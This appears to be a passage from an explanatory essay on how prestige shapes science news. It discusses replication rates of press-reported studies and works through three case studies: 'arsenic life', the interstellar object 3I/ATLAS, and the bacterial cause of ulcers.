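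All 47 studies had already made the news, so these figures measure how widely a story spread once a newspaper had picked it up. Gonon and colleagues suggest that a study may need to appear in a prominent journal to get noticed, and that a famous university with a powerful press office then helps it reach more newspapers. Nobody has tested this directly. Editors could also be more willing to print a story because it comes from a university their readers have heard of.

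### What became of the reported findings

Gonon and colleagues also followed up the ten ADHD studies that newspapers had reported most. By 2011, other research had confirmed two, refuted three and substantially weakened four. Nobody had properly retested the tenth, but its main conclusion looked unlikely.

In one of the refuted studies, published in *The Lancet* in 1999, researchers scanned the brains of six adults with ADHD and 30 without it. They reported that a protein that clears away the chemical messenger dopamine was 70 percent more abundant in those with the disorder. The study led to 37 newspaper articles, and a headline in *The Boston Globe* said brain scans might serve as a test for ADHD. Eleven later studies and an analysis that combined such results found no clear difference. In one of the weakened studies, 49 percent of children with ADHD carried a gene variant, compared with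 21 percent of other children. Later research put the figures at 23 and 17 percent.

Seven of the ten studies were the first to investigate their question, and none of those seven held up well. Other researchers confirmed two of the remaining three. One found that sugar does not make children hyperactive, which earlier work had already suggested, and the other estimated how many young people were taking Ritalin.

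Gonon and colleagues' results show only that wide press coverage, which was partly related to a university's rank, did not guarantee that a finding would hold up. They did not test whether famous universities produce unreliable research. They checked only the ten most reported studies, so nobody knows whether the other 37 did any better, and they did not compare how studies from higher-ranked and lower-ranked universities fared.

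Ten studies of one disorder are also a small sample. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017), started with 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a possible cause or sign of it, such as a gene or a habit. Other scientists had already combined these studies in meta-analyses, which pool all the research on a question to get a better estimate than any single study can give. Newspapers had reported 156 of the 4,723.

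Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted a finding as confirmed if the meta-analysis agreed about whether there was an effect and in which direction, and if the original effect was no more than twice as large as the pooled one. By this standard, about half of the reported findings held up:

| Studies that newspapers reported | Number | Confirmed by the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| First study of a question | 53 | 34% |
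| Later study of the same question | 103 | 56% |
| Psychiatry | 38 | 26% |
| Neurology | 41 | 63% |
| Other diseases, such as breast cancer | 77 | 52% |
| All | 156 | 49% |

Some unconfirmed findings described a real link but made it look more than twice as strong as it was. Meta-analyses can also be wrong, especially when scientists have not published their negative results. The table has no figures for the studies that newspapers ignored, so it doesn't show that they choose worse studies than they would at random. But it gives readers a rough idea of how much confidence a health story deserves before they know anything else about it.

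Newspapers covered 13 percent of first studies but only 2.4 percent of later ones. All 53 of the first studies they covered had found a link, although 43 percent of the first studies in the database had found none. A striking first result is more likely than a dull one to be partly due to chance, so when newspapers choose striking results, they report many effects that will probably look smaller in later studies. This fits the estimate by Wu and colleagues that psychology papers with more media attention are less likely to replicate.

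Dumas-Mallet and colleagues studied the prestige of journals, not universities. Newspapers covered a much larger share of the papers in prestigious journals, but prestige had little to do with whether first studies held up. For links to genes and other things people can't choose, meta-analyses confirmed 41 percent of the reported first studies in five top journals, including *Nature* and *The Lancet*, compared with 33 percent of all such first studies. Later studies in the same five journals did far better, with 15 of 17 confirmed. Seventeen studies are too few to prove much, but perhaps top journals accept first studies because they are exciting and later ones because they are large and careful.

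### What to infer from a famous university's name

When a news story says that "researchers at a famous university found" a new cause of a disease, the finding has about a 34 percent chance of holding up by these figures, if it comes from the first study of its question. How much the university's name should change that estimate depends on how much more often such names appear on findings that hold up than on findings that fail. Suppose, generously, that famous universities produce 50 percent of the reported findings that hold up and 40 percent of those that fail. The name then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the chance from 34 to 39 percent.

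Learning that the study tested someone else's earlier finding would raise the chance from 34 to 56 percent. A university's name would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to raise it as much. No evidence suggests that affiliation is nearly that informative about published research, and it made no difference in Wu and colleagues' estimates for psychology. A reader with time for only one question should therefore ask whether anyone had found the same thing before.

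A newspaper report of a claim from a famous university can be less reliable than one from elsewhere if the university's name made the editor less careful. In an invented example, 60 percent of claims from famous universities are sound, compared with 50 percent from other universities. An editor trusts the famous universities and prints 6 percent of their claims without checking. She checks claims from the other universities with outside specialists, and prints 3 percent of the sound ones and 1 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 claims from each group, she prints 36 sound and 24 unsound claims from famous universities, and 15 sound and five unsound claims from the others. The printed claims from the other universities are therefore more reliable, with 75 percent sound compared with 60 percent, even though the famous universities do better research.

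Real editors may not behave like this, and Bottesini's journalists apparently did not. The example shows that the reliability of a university's research is a separate question from the reliability of news about it, which depends on what the newsroom did to check the story. Readers can sometimes judge that checking by whether the article quotes a specialist who had no part in the study.

Prestige is easier to defend as a reason to examine a claim than as a reason to believe it, because examining a claim requires less evidence. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being right, and a laboratory could test it in five days. If the claim were true, the result would save the laboratory 100 days of work. The test would save ten days on average and take five, so the laboratory should run it even while thinking the claim is probably false. Scientists have also chosen to investigate much less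 likely ideas, including reports of bacteria that build their DNA with arsenic and the suggestion that the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS was an alien craft.

A reporter who opens the Harvard paper first is making a similar bet, and it may be a good one if Harvard produces somewhat more work worth reading. If the paper turns out to be weak, the reporter has lost an hour. But publishing a story for the same reason can mislead readers. They see only the papers that got coverage, not the ones the reporter opened and put aside, and they may reasonably assume that somebody checked them. They then take the reporter's choice as a reason to believe the paper, when the reporter chose it for its affiliation.

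Repetition makes this worse, because a reader who sees the same finding in several newspapers may feel that several sources have confirmed it. But all 37 newspaper articles about the dopamine study described the same six patients. The articles show that many editors found the story interesting, but newspapers that simply repeat a claim, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, add no evidence for it.

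People also routinely name universities when they write about research. The news release about the archaeology study introduces its authors as "a team from Harvard University", although one of the three also has a post at Stanford and another also works for a magazine. The counts of papers and releases would be the same if the team had worked elsewhere. By contrast, the short training video that Berger, Kerkhof and Noske (2026) made for *Improving science literacy in the newsroom* tells journalists to check a study's funding, sample, statistics, causal claims and graphics, but does not list the authors' university.

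### What the press leaves out

Relying on prestige also keeps sound research from reaching the public. In the example of the careful editor, a sound claim from an ordinary university had a 3 percent chance of getting into the paper, half the chance of one from a famous university. Her extra checks made the news from ordinary universities more reliable, but they also left out 485 of every 500 sound claims from those universities.

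This filter matters less to scientists than to everyone else, because specialists can find a paper in a journal whether or not a newspaper mentions it, while patients, voters and officials mostly can't. But Gonon and colleagues point to evidence that researchers cite a study more often when newspapers have reported it, so a paper that the press ignores may also get less attention from scientists.

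Yang and colleagues say that important ideas have often come from outside the elite and gone unnoticed for years, citing the geneticist Barbara McClintock and the biochemist Katalin Karikó. Both waited a long time for recognition and eventually won Nobel Prizes. But they are odd examples of outsiders, because McClintock worked at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Karikó at the University of Pennsylvania, two of the best-known research institutions in the United States. Their cases show that working at a famous institution doesn't guarantee attention. Overlooked work from little-known universities is harder to identify because much of it may still be unrecognized.

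Social media covers a wider range of research than the mainstream press. Twitter users mentioned 27.5 percent of the papers in Yang's sample, more than eight times the share in the mainstream press, and the top 50 universities' share of this coverage was close to their share of citations. Many of the users were scientists, who mostly wrote about their own fields, and more than three quarters of their posts about papers were about work from other universities. A reporter who follows a few good specialists could find research that no press office has promoted. However, a single post was enough to count as coverage, and when Yang and colleagues accounted for audience size, Twitter also leaned more heavily towards elite universities.

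News coverage of archaeology also varies by the country studied. The seven journals in the archaeology study published 86 papers about China and Taiwan, more than about any other country, and the American news sources covered 26 percent of them, compared with 38 percent of the papers about the United Kingdom. After adjusting for the journal, the subject and whether there was a press release, the odds of coverage were about three times as high for British archaeology. Papers about the United Kingdom were also much more likely to have a release on EurekAlert!. The difference in coverage disappeared when Alex and colleagues left out *Antiquity*, so it may not apply to the most prominent journals. But a reader who knew archaeology only from the news would get a distorted idea of where archaeologists are making discoveries.

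Negative findings may be the largest group of true claims missing from the press. Newspapers reported 53 first studies in Dumas-Mallet's sample, and meta-analyses failed to confirm 35 of them. Scientists had published 398 later studies that found no effect or the opposite effect in these cases, but newspapers reported only one. The original 35 studies had led to 234 newspaper articles. Only four articles reported that one of these findings had failed, and all four were about the same study, a 2003 paper in *Science* that linked a gene to depression in people who had been through stressful events.

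A prestigious source doesn't seem to help a negative result get much press coverage. In 1999 a team led by the psychiatrist Joseph Biederman reported that children who took medication for ADHD were much less likely to abuse drugs later, and newspapers ran 18 articles about it. In 2008 the same team published a longer follow-up in a more prestigious journal and found that the medication made no difference. Gonon and colleagues found no newspaper that reported it.

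## Three claims and what it took to test them

Newspapers seldom report that a finding has failed, so readers often hear a surprising claim and never learn how it turned out. Three famous claims show how scientists find out. In December 2010, NASA presented a bacterium that supposedly used arsenic in place of phosphorus. In July 2025, a Harvard astronomer and two colleagues suggested that an object from outside the solar system might be an alien craft. In the early 1980s, two little-known doctors in Perth, Australia, claimed that a bacterium causes ulcers, and theirs is the only one of the three claims that held up.

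To test such a claim, researchers look for a rival explanation of the same evidence, and then for an observation that would differ depending on which explanation is right. Evidence that both explanations predict equally well can't show which is right.

### Arsenic life

All known life needs phosphorus. Phosphate, which is phosphorus combined with oxygen, forms part of the backbone of DNA. Arsenic is chemically similar to phosphorus and forms a compound called arsenate, which is poisonous partly because cells can take it up in place of phosphate. Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a researcher with NASA funding, and 11 colleagues reported that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could live on arsenate when phosphate was scarce, and that it built arsenic into its DNA.

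NASA had invited reporters to hear about "an astrobiology finding that will impact the search for evidence of extraterrestrial life". Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that people online guessed NASA had found aliens. The journal *Science* refused to release the paper early, so outside specialists could not cite its findings to correct the rumours.

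Wolfe-Simon's team had two main pieces of evidence. Without added phosphate, the bacteria (GFAJ-1) grew only when the researchers supplied arsenate. The team also found arsenic in gel slices containing the bacteria's DNA, and estimated that it had replaced about 4 percent of the phosphorus.

Specialists quickly suggested contamination instead. The medium contained a trace of phosphate, perhaps enough for the bacteria to grow slowly, and arsenate from the medium could have stuck to the DNA without forming part of it. The claim was also chemically unlikely, because water rapidly breaks the kind of bond that would hold arsenic in DNA. *Science* delayed the print version for six months and published it with eight critical comments, a number that Times Higher Education's *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* calls unprecedented.

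One of the critics, the University of British Columbia microbiologist Rosemary Redfield, obtained the bacteria from the original team and repeated the work with colleagues at Princeton. *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bacteria would not grow in the original medium until the researchers added a small amount of a nutrient such as the amino acid glutamate. After that, the bacteria grew equally well with and without arsenate, and their growth depended on how much phosphate they had.

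This did not explain why Wolfe-Simon's cultures without arsenate, which had contained the same trace of phosphate, had not grown. Reaves and colleagues suggested that her team's arsenate might have contained an impurity that fed the bacteria as glutamate did, but they could not confirm this.

They had clearer results about the DNA. If arsenic had replaced 4 percent of the phosphorus, there would be a weak bond about every 25 units along each strand, and the DNA should fall apart in water. Wolfe-Simon's team had suggested that something inside the cell might protect these bonds, so Reaves and colleagues purified the DNA to remove any such protection and stored it for two months. It remained in long pieces, which implied that any arsenic atoms were at least 25,000 units apart.

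The researchers also washed the DNA three times with water, which removed most of the arsenate. They then purified it further in a centrifuge, cut it up with enzymes and measured what was left with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. At the 4 percent level, they expected an arsenate signal of about 122,000 in the sample with the most DNA. The signal was 373, and plain water gave 329. They could rule out anything above roughly 0.1 percent. The arsenic in the original gel was consistent with both explanations, but it would be expected to wash off only if it was contamination.

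A second team published its own tests in *Science* at the same time. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, the two studies suggested that the microbe was very good at isolating arsenic inside its cells but did not need it to live or reproduce. So GFAJ-1 is highly resistant to arsenic but still needs phosphorus.

*Science* did not retract the original paper until July 2025. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, explained that in 2012 the journal's editors retracted papers only for data manipulation. The journal now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions, even if nobody was dishonest. Thorp and a fellow editor wrote in a blog post that the evidence pointed to contamination.

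Most of the authors objected. They wrote, "we stand by the data as reported," and said that arguments over what data mean are a normal part of science. One of them, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that they had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the 2012 studies had not faithfully reproduced the team's experimental conditions. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments to answer their critics in the years since.

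Anbar is right that the later team changed the medium, which makes its growth results less decisive. But the team grew the bacteria with matching amounts of arsenate and phosphate before testing the DNA, and a different nutrient does not explain why the arsenic washed off. His complaint about the retraction is a separate matter, since someone can think journals should retract papers only for misconduct and still accept that this paper was wrong. Readers who had followed the 2012 studies already had good reason to reject the claim before the retraction, which added no experimental evidence.

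### 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025, a survey telescope in Chile discovered an object moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it. Astronomers named it 3I/ATLAS because it was the third known object to enter the solar system from outside. Within weeks, Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, and two co-authors from the Initiative for Interstellar Studies in London asked whether it might be a spacecraft.

In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) were more cautious than much of the coverage. They call the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and say they do not necessarily believe its hypothesis. They write that "by far the most likely" explanation is that 3I/ATLAS is natural, and probably a comet. They thought the idea was worth examining because a hostile craft could be disastrous and because their calculations could be useful for later interstellar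 objects.

News coverage gave prominence to Loeb's affiliation. In June 2026, the headline of International Business Times UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) included the words "Harvard Physicist Claims 12-Billion-Year-Old Relic Is an Alien Probe". The headline named neither Loeb nor Adam Hibberd, the paper's first author, and it presented a possibility that the paper called unlikely as a claim. Loeb is an expert in astrophysics who once chaired Harvard's astronomy department, but he is best known for work on black holes and the early universe, and this question was mostly one for comet specialists.

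Hibberd and colleagues listed nine considerations in favour of the object being technological. One was that it would pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They calculated the chance of it passing that close to each planet if it kept the same path but arrived at a random time. The chances were 5.5, 4.0 and 2.2 percent respectively, which multiply to about 0.005 percent.

This figure exaggerates the coincidence because the authors chose the three planets after they knew the path. There are 56 ways to choose three planets out of eight. If any three would have seemed equally striking, the chance is closer to 0.3 percent, and other features of the orbit could have caught their attention. They also took the object's distance from Earth as a possible sign of stealth, although a close approach would surely have looked suspicious too. They admit that people see patterns in random scatter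 and that three interstellar objects are a very small sample.

Even a real coincidence would not make it likely that 3I/ATLAS was a spacecraft. Suppose, for illustration, that one interstellar object in a million is artificial, and that an artificial one is 100 times more likely than a natural one to take such a path. The chance that 3I/ATLAS was artificial would then be about one in 10,000.

The stronger argument was that nobody had detected any gas. A comet is a lump of ice and dust that gives off gas as the Sun warms it, forming a hazy cloud called a coma. If 3I/ATLAS was bare rock, its brightness implied that it was about 20 kilometres wide, and objects that large should be extremely rare. A comet could be much smaller, because most of the light would come from the coma. Astronomers had already seen some fuzziness, but Hibberd and colleagues thought the object's motion might have blurred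 the images.

If 3I/ATLAS was a comet, gas should appear, and it soon did. The James Webb Space Telescope found a coma unusually rich in carbon dioxide (Space Daily, *3I/ATLAS is only the third confirmed interstellar object ever detected*, 2026). Hubble Space Telescope images showed that the object's solid part was less than about six kilometres across. These findings resolved the problem of the missing gas and most of the problem about size.

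Hibberd and colleagues had also made a prediction that anyone could check. If the object was a craft meant to intercept Earth or send a probe, the best arrival dates were between 21 November and 5 December 2025. They deserve credit for naming dates in advance, but nothing arrived. Because they had described several possible plans for the craft, the failure counts mainly against the plan to intercept Earth or send a probe.

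Radio astronomers took the possibility seriously enough to look for signals. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports a search for narrowband radio signals, the type that human spacecraft use. It found no credible ones, and neither did similar searches, including one by Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) with the Allen Telescope Array in California. None of these searches could have detected a craft that wasn't transmitting, so their results are weaker evidence than the gas.

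Chris Lintott, an Oxford astronomer who had studied where the object came from, called the suggestion "nonsense on stilts". NASA officials said at a press conference in November 2025 that the object looked and behaved like a comet. The observations, rather than the force of Lintott's remark, justify his confidence.

Loeb continued to list unexplained features and argued that scientists should investigate anomalies instead of dismissing them. He and others had proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for classifying interstellar objects. *The Loeb Scale* (2025) put 3I/ATLAS at level 4, partly because of its apparent size and lack of gas. According to *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026), level 4 means that an object deserves a documented plan for further tests, and the levels are not probabilities of artificial origin.

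This reasonably justifies looking, but it gives much less support for still considering a craft a serious possibility after the tests. Hibberd and colleagues mention a Stanisław Lem novel in which a spaceship disguises itself as a comet by covering itself in a crust and giving off gas. Observing gas could not refute that idea, but it wouldn't support it over an ordinary comet either, and a disguised spaceship was far less likely to begin with.

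By 2026 astronomers were investigating what kind of comet 3I/ATLAS was. In June, CBS News' *Interstellar comet that zoomed past Earth could be oldest and coldest object* (2026) reported that it might be nearly three times as old as the solar system. In July, *More clues surface about the origins of interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS* (Cooper, 2026) reported that observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile supported similar ones by Webb. According to ESO's *Older than the Sun*, the comet's chemistry suggests that it formed on the outskirts of an old star system. In September, Cyrielle Opitom, who co-led the Very Large Telescope study, discussed the object as a comet in the interview *We had a visitor from a distant corner of our Galaxy* (Todd, 2026).

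Loeb was therefore right that the object was unusual and that it deserved close study. Its unusual features turned out to be evidence about how comets form around other stars.

### Bacteria and ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in a sample from a patient's inflamed stomach. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Two years later Barry Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, joined Warren to find out whether the bacteria mattered.

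Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, describes Marshall and Warren's first large study, from 1982. The two researchers examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, the part of the intestine just below the stomach. They concluded that the bacteria were probably involved in causing ulcers.

The result was striking, but an obvious rival explanation was that excess acid caused the ulcers and the bacteria then moved into the damaged tissue. Patients with ulcers would have the bacteria whether the bacteria or the acid was the cause. Marshall and Warren acknowledged in *The Lancet* in 1984 that a study of this type could not prove cause and effect.

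That year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. He became ill, and doctors found that his stomach was inflamed and contained the bacteria. The title of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, repeats a common mistake, because Marshall never developed an ulcer. His experiment was good evidence that the bacteria could inflame a stomach, but it didn't show whether they could cause ulcers.

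To test whether the bacteria caused ulcers, researchers had to remove the bacteria and see whether the ulcers stayed away. Between 1985 and 1987, Marshall and his colleagues treated 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. After a year, ulcers had come back in 84 percent of patients who still had the bacteria and 21 percent of those who did not.

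The difference was large, but critics could still doubt the cause. Although the trial had assigned treatments at random, the difference was between patients whose infection had cleared and those whose infection had not, and these groups might have differed in other ways. Bismuth might also have healed the stomach lining directly. And because it turns stools black, patients could guess what they were taking.

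Later trials dealt with these objections. In 1992 David Graham and colleagues in Houston reported on 47 patients whose ulcers had healed on an acid-reducing drug alone. All of them were still infected, and 95 percent developed another ulcer. In 1993 Austrian researchers left out bismuth, giving some patients an acid-reducing drug and others the same drug with two antibiotics. Ulcers returned in about 85 percent of the first group and fewer than one in ten of the second. These results made it very hard to explain the cure without the bacteria.

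In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel of 14 people with no stake in the dispute to hear the evidence from both sides. The panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The usual story is that the medical establishment ignored them. *Publish or perish* says, "Nobody believed them." Gastroenterologists, who specialise in the digestive system, did resist at first. In 1983 their Australian society accepted 59 of 67 submissions for its annual meeting and rejected Marshall's. Reviewers for *The Lancet* were also negative about the 1984 paper.

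Microbiologists were more receptive. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, reports that Marshall's 1983 talk at a microbiologists' workshop in Brussels drew substantial interest, and that several of them soon found the bacteria in their own patients. By 1989 scientists had published well over 100 papers on the subject. The makers of the best-selling acid drugs did not organise any resistance, although they stood to lose a great deal.

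Thagard adds that the evidence about ulcers was still meagre in the mid-1980s. Even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed to hear speakers promote it without careful experiments. One American specialist, David Peura, told the Sun Journal that "everybody tried to disprove it and couldn't, so we all became believers". Acceptance came about ten years after the 1984 paper, but only one year after the Austrian trial. Prejudice caused some of the delay, and much of the rest was the time needed to recruit patients and see whether their ulcers returned.

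Another part of the legend concerns the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people in 1954 and found no bacteria in their stomachs, using a method that could not detect the spiral kind. Many accounts blame his authority for ending research on the bacterial theory of ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) used software to search the English-language literature of the preceding decade and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned it. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria and other teams could not repeat their results, while treatments that reduced acid seemed to work.

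A few researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, published in 2026, argues that doctors have mistaken an association for a cause, and cites a suggestion that the infection only stops ulcers from healing. Most infected people never get an ulcer, and drugs such as aspirin cause many stomach ulcers without the infection. But the objection about association applies much more to the 1982 study than to trials that removed the bacteria. The suggestion about healing is also hard to reconcile with Graham's patients, whose ulcers healed while they were infected and then came back.

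### What a non-expert could have checked

| | Arsenic life | 3I/ATLAS | Ulcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | NASA-funded researchers, in *Science* | A Harvard astronomer and two co-authors | A pathologist and a trainee doctor in Perth |
| First evidence | Growth with arsenate, arsenic found with DNA | An unusual orbit, no gas detected | Bacteria in all 13 duodenal ulcer patients |
| Rival explanation | Contamination | A comet whose gas was not yet detectable | Bacteria infecting existing ulcers |
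| Deciding evidence | Purified DNA, 2012 | Gas and a small solid core, 2025 | Antibiotic trials, 1988–1993 |

Someone who had trusted the most prestigious source would have picked the wrong claims. In each case, the source's standing was a poor guide to what later evidence showed. But these three cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show that prestige is generally misleading.

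On the day a claim was announced, a non-expert could have asked how much accepted knowledge would have to be wrong for it to be true. Arsenic life conflicted with what was known about the chemistry of living things, so one team's experiment was not nearly enough to establish it. The claim that bacteria cause ulcers contradicted less accepted knowledge than it seemed to. Doctors already knew that bacteria cause many diseases, and scientists had seen spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century.

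It would also have helped to read exactly what the claimants had written. The conclusion of the paper on 3I/ATLAS said that the object was probably a comet. Marshall and Warren were equally open in their 1984 paper about what they had not proved. A reader needs no training to understand either statement.

Over the following months and years, non-experts could have looked for independent confirmation, which Sagan put first among his tools for sceptical thinking. Nobody independently confirmed the arsenic-life claim, and in 2012 two teams reported results against it. Astronomers could not repeat the flyby of 3I/ATLAS, but they could observe the object with other telescopes. For ulcers, readers had to separate two claims. Several teams had found the bacteria in patients by the mid-1980s, but the evidence that killing them cured ulcers came later.

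The reaction of specialists is harder to use, because a non-expert has to choose the right ones. Comet researchers were clearly the right people to ask about 3I/ATLAS. In the ulcer case, microbiologists could say whether the bacteria were real, but they had no special knowledge of what makes an ulcer return. A non-expert who asked only gastroenterologists in 1984 would probably have heard that Marshall was wrong. Asking them why would have revealed that nobody had yet done a proper treatment trial, which was a good reason to wait for one rather than dismiss the idea.

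Non-experts could also have watched how the researchers responded to such criticism. Marshall ran the trial that his critics said was missing. Wolfe-Simon's co-authors defended their interpretation but, as Alberts complained, did not produce the experiments that might have supported it.

Other steps required training. Chemists had to know that water breaks arsenic bonds, and microbiologists had to purify the DNA well enough to test for those bonds. Comet specialists had to judge whether the absence of a gas signal meant anything so far from the Sun. A newspaper reader would be unlikely to guess that black stools could compromise the blinding of a trial.

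For ulcer patients, however, the simple checks were sometimes enough. Thagard notes that in 1996, two years after the panel's recommendation, many doctors were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs. Some patients had read about the antibiotic trials in the press and had to tell their doctors about them.
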